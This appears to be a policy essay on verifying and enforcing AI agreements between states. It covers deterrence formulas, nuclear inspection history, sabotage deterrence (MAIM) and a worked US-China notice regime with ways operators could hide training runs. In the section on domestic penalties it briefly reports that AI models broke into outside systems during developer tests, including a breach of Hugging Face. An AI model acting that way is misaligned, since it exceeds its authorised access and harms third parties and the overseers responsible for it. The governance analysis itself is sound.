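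The norm on testing is the easiest to apply because releases are public. When Anthropic released a model to partners in September 2026 without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access, the press reported it. Governments could agree on a short list of tests and a standard report, and treat a release without the report as a violation. They would still argue about the quality of the tests, but it would be clear whether anyone had broken the rule.

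### When cheating stops paying

How strong the reaction must be depends on how likely inspectors are to notice. Suppose a state receives benefits worth *R* from an agreement. Undetected cheating would bring it a further gain, *G*. If inspectors catch it in time, it makes no gain, loses the benefits and suffers a penalty, *L*. With a detection probability of *p*, cheating is worth on average

(1 − *p*) × (*R* + *G*) − *p* × *L*,

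while keeping the rule is worth *R*. Cheating therefore fails to pay when

*p* ≥ *G* ÷ (*G* + *R* + *L*).

If a party would gain 10 from a violation, faces a penalty of 5 if caught and has no benefits to lose, inspectors must catch at least 67 per cent of violations to deter it. If being caught would also lose it benefits worth 15, the required rate falls to 33 per cent. Much weaker inspection is therefore enough when an agreement provides valuable benefits that violators would lose.

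The result changes if inspectors find the violation only after the model is finished. The cheater then keeps *G*, and the condition becomes

*p* ≥ *G* ÷ (*R* + *L*).

| Situation | *G* | *R* | *L* | Detection needed if caught in time | Detection needed if caught too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 10 | 0 | 5 | 67% | No rate is enough |
| Penalty and benefits | 10 | 15 | 5 | 33% | 50% |
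| Much larger gain | 100 | 15 | 5 | 83% | No rate is enough |
| Lasting monopoly | 1,000 | 15 | 5 | 98% | No rate is enough |

The last row probably understates the problem, because a state with a lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI might ignore the penalty. Its partners would need benefits and penalties worth 2,000 in total to bring the required detection probability back to 33 per cent, and few governments could credibly offer or threaten that much. The partners would do better to reduce the gain, by stopping a forbidden run early or by making sure that one secret model would not decide a conflict.

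The numbers are invented, and real leaders don't calculate averages so neatly. They are deterred by how likely they think they are to be caught, so a regime that publicises the violations it has caught may deter more than an equally good one that doesn't.

The formula also assumes that punishment always follows detection. If partners respond to only half the violations that inspectors find, the detection probability needed in the second row rises from 33 to 67 per cent. If they respond to fewer than a third, even perfect detection is not enough to deter a violation.

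### North Korea and Iran

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but IAEA analysts found signs of several operations in samples. When the agency asked in 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board sent the case to the UN Security Council, which only called on North Korea to reconsider. China opposed sanctions, and American officials who considered bombing the reactor feared a war on the Korean peninsula.

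In 1994 the United States offered North Korea fuel oil and two new reactors in exchange for freezing its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted eight years, then collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions five days later, 14 years after the IAEA's discovery and too late to stop North Korea from getting the bomb. North Korea expelled inspectors again in 2009. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

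The inspectors had done their job, but governments had failed to agree in advance on how to penalize a refused inspection. Wasil and colleagues note that even after the Security Council votes for sanctions, each country has to put them into effect itself.

Governments eventually used force against Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

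The strikes have also left inspectors unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium, which they should normally do every month. By the IAEA's last count, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for perhaps ten bombs. Shortly before the strikes, Iran had also told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports.

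The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its Supreme Leader and striking military sites. Accounts differ on how much this war has affected the nuclear programme. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported in October that nuclear facilities had been hit, while Reuters reported no major strikes on them since June 2025. Both reports can be true if the later damage was small. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

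Iran told the agency that month that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and said it had no guarantee that inspection findings would not be used to plan new attacks. Iran has an obvious interest in making this argument, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse it of stonewalling. But its fear is not absurd, because the United States sits on the board that receives the findings.

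In the formula, force increased the penalty but lowered the probability of detection. An AI agreement backed by air strikes would face the same problem, because declaring a data centre would also identify it as a target. Bombs can destroy chips and halt a training run, but somebody can carry the weights away beforehand on a portable drive.

Iran also had less to lose by 2025, because the United States had left the 2015 deal in 2018 and withdrawn the promised sanctions relief. In the formula's example, removing the benefits doubles the share of violations that inspectors need to catch.

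### Responding to ambiguous findings

Inspectors will more often find something odd than prove a violation. A repeated calculation may not match the original result, or a whistleblower may know only part of what happened. Baker and colleagues suggest responses of increasing severity.

| Response | What it involves | Cost to an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The operator explains the discrepancy, perhaps through a standing commission | Little |
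| Focused investigation | Inspectors take more samples and interview more staff at the suspect site | Time and disruption |
| More intrusive checks | Tests reveal more detail, and more people may read the declared records | Some loss of secrecy |
| Precautionary pause | Some or all chips go off during the investigation | Lost computing |
| Partial penalty | Partners withdraw part of the benefits or threaten to | Part of what it gained by joining |

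For the more intrusive checks, the operator's employees could read the records first. Inspectors would see the code only as a last resort.

The steps need deadlines. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes about 29 days, so if each of the first three steps took ten days, the run would be over before a pause began. Pausing the suspect chips early avoids this, though it would not stop a hidden data centre. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, idling 100,000 chips for a week costs about $34 million, around 1 per cent of their purchase price. That is expensive but bearable for a false alarm, and the agreement could compensate operators found innocent.

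Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish on its own. If an honest operator leaves an unexplained discrepancy after one inspection in ten on average, the chance of four or more in ten inspections is about 1 per cent. Such a pattern would justify a response even if no single finding did. This calculation assumes that the discrepancies are independent, but one faulty instrument could produce all four.

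Punishing members on weak evidence also makes honesty less attractive, because members who keep the rule may be punished too. In the example, if a tenth of honest members lose their benefits and suffer the penalty by mistake, the detection probability needed to deter violations rises from 33 to 40 per cent. Severe penalties should therefore require strong evidence.

If a state refuses an inspection, inspectors may never find evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat the refusal as a violation, or as grounds to presume that the state has something to hide. Under such a rule, everyone would have known the consequence of North Korea's 1993 refusal in advance.

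An agreement also needs a rule for deciding when to impose penalties. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties approve any enforcement, to prevent abuse. In an agreement between the United States and China, that could give the accused state a veto. The 2015 Iran deal avoided this problem with a "snapback" rule. UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The sanctions did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites, but the procedure worked as designed. An AI agreement could likewise suspend chip deliveries automatically unless the parties agreed to continue them.

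The usual response to a violation between equals is to withhold whatever the violator withheld. After Russia stopped New START inspections, the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons, but neither could properly check the other. Such a response is proportionate and easy to predict, but it reduces verification on both sides, so the parties to an AI agreement should try to withhold benefits before they withhold information.

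### Penalties already in use at home

Governments have more power over companies than over each other, and by late 2026 American and European authorities were using some of that power. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed both companies in October. Each 50-page demand covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October.

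The FTC has authority over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can more easily pursue a company that misled customers about its safeguards than one that openly took a dangerous risk. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, only for breaking a later order. Even without a fine, an investigation can harm a company. Anthropic told investors that one could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. The company also expected more than its share of government scrutiny. If companies come to see enforcement as political, they may worry more about their relations with the government than about the safety rule.

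The European case concerns the break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests and a similar incident at OpenAI, which disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

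The Commission's legal position is uncertain, because the incidents happened during tests and may fall under the AI Act's exemption for research. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute that the Act extends that far. Such disputes arise when a rule does not define the violation in advance. Even if the case goes ahead, at least five months will have passed between the first disclosure and a formal investigation.

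The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. Suppose a company gains 10 per cent of its yearly sales by breaking a rule. If regulators take away the gain and also impose the maximum fine, they must catch at least about 77 per cent of violations to deter the company. If the company keeps the gain, the fine will not deter it even if regulators catch every violation. The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale is therefore a stronger threat than the fine.

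Penalties for incidents can also discourage developers from reporting them, which matters because the public learned of these breaches largely from the developers themselves. American aviation regulators waive the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. A norm that AI developers report incidents would need similar leniency for prompt reports and a much heavier penalty for concealment.

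### Threats of sabotage between states

Some analysts expect states to skip penalties and attack the forbidden project directly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The expectation of sabotage by rivals would deter any state from making an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could strike without being destroyed in return.

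In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds, as the United States had tried to do in Iran, so the saboteur need not reveal itself. They consider frontier projects easy targets because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block chip supplies for months or years. They recommend a series of escalating steps, from minor disruption to severe attacks, and talks about what would trigger each one.

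The main trigger for sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Critics doubt that rivals could detect this in advance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as the scheme requires. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. METR's work at Anthropic supports these doubts about monitoring, since even evaluators with internal data could estimate the company's pace only within wide limits, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less.

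Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate vague limits. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating, and nobody has tested them. But the last stage of automating research may look much like the stage before, whereas a cyberattack that blacks out a country is obvious. David Abecassis of MIRI also thinks recursive self-improvement could be over within days or weeks, too fast for a response, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

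Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. Sabotage takes away the gain but adds no penalty, so *R* and *L* are both zero and the deterrence condition requires a 100 per cent chance of detection. A state with any chance of escaping notice might as well try, since it would risk only the money spent on the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still slow the project by forcing the state to spend heavily on protection, and would push the state towards less alarming methods.

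*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists further conditions: a state must be able and willing to sabotage its rival, and must have a way to do it more than once. It notes that large training runs might be relatively easy to disrupt, but questions whether governments would develop the methods quickly enough. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is similarly sceptical. There is some evidence for both sides in Iran's case. Repeated attacks set back its enrichment, and nobody has shown that it built a bomb. But the threat of attack did not persuade it to stop, and the attacks left a stock of uranium that nobody can account for. China could also retaliate against the United States far more heavily than Iran could.

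Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many of these dangers come from the race itself, because frightened states would consider sabotage even if no one had a theory of it. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to push rivals towards inspection. That is plausible only if states believe inspection would protect them from attack, and Iran's government now says the opposite.

Other proposals would make attacks less tempting. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes strengthening the American AI industry so that it could survive disruption. Resilience can lower *G*, because a secret lead is worth less against a country that can withstand it. However, a hardened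 data centre is also harder for a rival to disable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

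## A first agreement between the United States and China, worked through

Governments need an agreement before they can punish violations of it. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted an obligation whose fulfilment the other could check.

### Where the talks stood

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed the subject in the United States on 20 September. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Because trade officials run the talks, they can discuss chip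 sales and AI safety together, but a tariff dispute could also delay the safety work.

The main American proposal was an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, which Bessent described as an emergency hotline. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that he hoped for shared protocols on AI agents that escape control and on non-state groups that misuse AI. He also said that laboratories were responsible for what their agents did and could slow their research at any time. Any laboratory can slow down, but if it does so alone it falls behind the others, which is a large part of the case for an agreement.

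Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week made the plan official. The White House announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It did not define an incident. It also announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, so in American statements the term now covers AI in general. China confirmed the channel and the November dialogue in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

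Bessent raised expectations again on 10 November when he said the dialogue in Shenzhen would be used to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

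Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged closer coordination on AI safety risks and human control of AI, but it does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. The most specific result was the pledge on military decisions that Bessent described afterwards. By early December there was no public sign of a separate dialogue session or a working alert channel. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

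### Reasons to expect little

Some of the strongest doubts come from within the American government. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. Bessent, who leads the talks, wants American laboratories to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne.

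Others point to mistrust between the two countries. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites the rivalry over the best models and accusations of AI theft, though its experts still see room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count those restrictions among the strains on the relationship.

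In an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but notes that it helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

Former American officials are more hopeful, and told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could see that as a reason to reveal little, which is how the circle of suspicion that Daley describes begins. In public, at least, China has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, a phrase from the headline of The Express Tribune's report (2026).

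The sceptics are right that nothing agreed in 2026 restrains either country. The incident channel could still be useful preparation for an agreement on advance notice, because both need named officials, a standard form and a deadline for replies to work.

Researchers have started to consider how the two countries could check such commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from past cooperation and examines how to turn policy goals into claims that somebody can check. The Safe AI Forum, which also supports dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published it on 24 November. The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Going by the labels, inspectors' visits would fall under oversight, repeat runs under proof, and meters or chip features under infrastructure.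 Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, with public authorities and companies involved.

### The terms of a modest agreement

This agreement is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented unless a source is given. It requires advance notice of large training runs and lets each side monitor the other's declared sites.

A Cold War precedent is the 1986 Stockholm agreement, in which 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give 42 days' notice of military exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection. The state receiving the request had to reply within 24 hours and admit inspectors within 36 hours of the request. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following year. The agreement made it harder to disguise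 preparations for a surprise attack as an exercise, though it did not limit the size of exercises.

An AI version could have four main terms:

1. Each government gives the other at least 30 days' notice before any company or public body under its authority starts a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The count includes further training of existing models and the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, wherever the chips are.
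2. Each government declares every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size that satellites can find.
3. Every three months, operators label each civilian site "training" or "inference only".
4. Military and intelligence agencies must give notice of their runs and declare the location and capacity of their sites, but they don't have to admit visitors or install meters.

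A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is low enough to produce regular notices. Developers that sell in Europe already have to track it under the AI Act. A site with 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach it at 40 per cent of full speed, and a site with 100,000 would take about three days.

Each notice gives the site, the starting date, the number of chips, the expected length and a rough range for the total amount of computation. It leaves out the code, the data and the model's design. A rival would still learn something about the developer's progress, but both countries send and receive these notices. China may also prefer this exchange to an offer of chips, since Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200s it was allowed to buy.

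The fourth term is a serious concession because a government could move a run it wanted to hide to a military site, where the other side would have to rely on satellites, informants and other intelligence. But demanding access to those sites would probably end the negotiations.

### The first year

| Month | Who declares what | What the other side checks or measures | What prompts a question |
|---|---|---|---|
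| 1 | Each government names an office that answers day and night | That messages arrive and staff reply | A missed reply |
| 2 | Operators report sites and chips to their own government, and the governments exchange lists | Satellite images, chip sales and intelligence | A large site missing from the list, or many more chips sold than declared |
| 3 | Operators label their civilian sites | Inspectors check 300 random chips at each of ten sites, and technicians begin fitting power meters | Missing chips |
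| 4 | Governments pass on the first notices | Whether the site could do the work in the time given | A run too large for its site |
| 5–6 | Operators start the first announced runs and report within 14 days of finishing | The rhythm and length of each run in the power readings | A run much longer than its notice |
| 7–11 | Operators update labels and chip counts every quarter | Up to six short-notice visits by each side, plus the meters | Signs of training with no notice in force |
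| 12 | Each government reports its unresolved questions | A joint commission compares staged violations with the alarms they raised | A staged violation that nobody noticed |

Suppose an American developer declares a planned training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed the run should take 29 days, but the power meters show a pattern typical of training for 45. If the chips kept up their expected speed, they did about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the developer declared. But breakdowns and restarts might have lowered their average to 26 per cent of full speed, in which case the declaration was accurate. China's office would ask for the record of interruptions, and its experts could compare the times with dips in the power readings.

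Training without a notice is harder to judge, since runs below the threshold are legal. At a site labelled "training", the meters would prompt a question once the rhythm had lasted long enough for the chips to reach half the threshold:

days before a question = 5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400).

This gives about 14 days for 10,000 chips and a day and a half for 100,000. The operator might reply that it had done several small runs in parallel, but it would then have to show separate records for each. At a site labelled "inference only", a full day of the rhythm would be enough to prompt a question.

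### From a question to an answer

Suppose the meters at a Chinese site with 50,000 H100s, labelled "inference only", start to record a pattern typical of training. The last column gives the most training the site could have done by each day, assuming it ran at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Day | What happens | Most training possible so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitoring program raises an alarm | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
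| 2 | The American office sends a question through the channel | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | The Chinese office must answer, with records of the site's work for those hours | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 | If the answer doesn't fit the readings, inspectors arrive | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 15 | Inspectors from both countries report what they found | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 20 | The joint commission meets, and each government states its conclusion | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |

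The United States gets its first answer three days after it asks, and a considered judgement after 18 days. The run could pass the notice threshold on the sixth day, before anyone visits. This delay is tolerable for a duty to give notice, because the violation is starting without warning, and the readings and records still exist after the run ends.

The same timetable would be risky under a cap, because a site with more than about 145,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 days. Governments that later wanted a cap at that level would need quicker answers, or a rule that the chips stop while inspectors investigate.

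Many questions would have innocent answers. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm so that about one innocent data centre in a thousand would trigger it each day. If the two countries declared 300 sites between them and real sites behaved like the simulated ones, there would be about 110 false alarms a year, or two a week. The offices could handle that many, and frequent questions would make each one seem less like an accusation.

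### Adding up the evidence

Suppose an operator secretly trains a model above the threshold at a declared civilian site. Assume that the power readings have a 50 per cent chance of exposing it, a spot check of the site's records 40 per cent, and an insider or intelligence agency 30 per cent. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 79 per cent.

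Three mediocre checks can therefore make a fairly good one. But they may share a weakness. The operator might run the training in a wing of the building that has its own generator and appears in no records, and staff it with a few loyal people. If there is a one-in-four chance that the operator has found a trick that defeats all three checks, the detection probability falls to

0.75 × 79 per cent ≈ 59 per cent.

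If the operator moves the run to a military site, the meters and spot checks no longer apply, and only the 30 per cent chance remains. A fourth check of the same declared records would add little in that case. Money spent on informants, or on finding out which weaknesses the checks share, would help more.

The detection probability inspectors need depends on what a cheat would gain. In the earlier example, where a cheat gains 10 and loses 20 if caught too late, they must catch at least half of all violations, so 59 per cent would be enough but 30 would not. But the operator could have carried out the same run legally by announcing it, so hiding it probably gains less. If the gain is 5, a detection probability of 25 per cent is enough, and hiding a run even at the military site no longer looks worth the risk. An agreement that requires notice of runs can therefore work with evidence that would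 be too weak for a cap.

The two sides could replace these invented probabilities with measured ones by staging violations. Each government would carry out 20 unannounced runs at its own sites during the year. Before each run, it would give the commission a hash of the plan, so that it could later prove the run was a test. Each government would have to reveal all 20 of its plans at the end of the year, because otherwise it could file a plan for a real violation and reveal it only if caught. The estimate would still be rough, since catching 10 of 20 staged runs is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent.

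### What could start when

| Timing | Parts of the agreement | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Contact offices, notices, site lists, satellite checks, chip counts, interviews and basic power meters | Political agreement, and legal power to make companies report |
| After a pilot | Recognising training from a large site's power use, repeating declared work in a shared facility, and network taps | Tests at a large site against people trying to cheat |
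| With new hardware | Tamper-resistant records on chips, location checks that a rival can trust, and a finished network gateway | Devices that both sides have examined, and time to replace or adapt millions of existing chips |

Technicians could install basic power meters now, but until a pilot has tested them at a large site, governments should treat the readings as a reason to ask questions, not as proof.

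The United States could pass on notices of large training runs only if companies reported them, and in 2025 the Trump administration revoked the federal order that had required them to do so. California's law would not fill the gap, because it concerns safety frameworks and reports on new models and incidents. Congress would have to require the reports, or the president would have to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation, which would give China little assurance. An administration that opposes strong regulation might accept a reporting duty with no limits attached, but it would still have to impose that duty on its own companies.

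### Who else has to take part

The two governments could exchange notices by themselves, but to check each other's chip lists they would need production figures from TSMC in Taiwan and from the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party to a treaty, so TSMC might have to supply its figures as a company. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei would have to report their output, which American officials would otherwise have to estimate.

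Companies can rent chips abroad, so the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand would have to let inspectors into large data centres used by American or Chinese developers. Some of these countries may resist becoming the place where two great powers inspect each other, and they could reasonably ask for copies of the notices in return for access.

Every company able to train a model above the threshold has to take part in the agreement. In the United States that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and in China it includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and the maker of the Kimi models. The cloud companies that rent them chips have to take part too, because they hold records of who used which chips and when. If one large cloud company stayed out, developers could train there without appearing in anyone's declaration.
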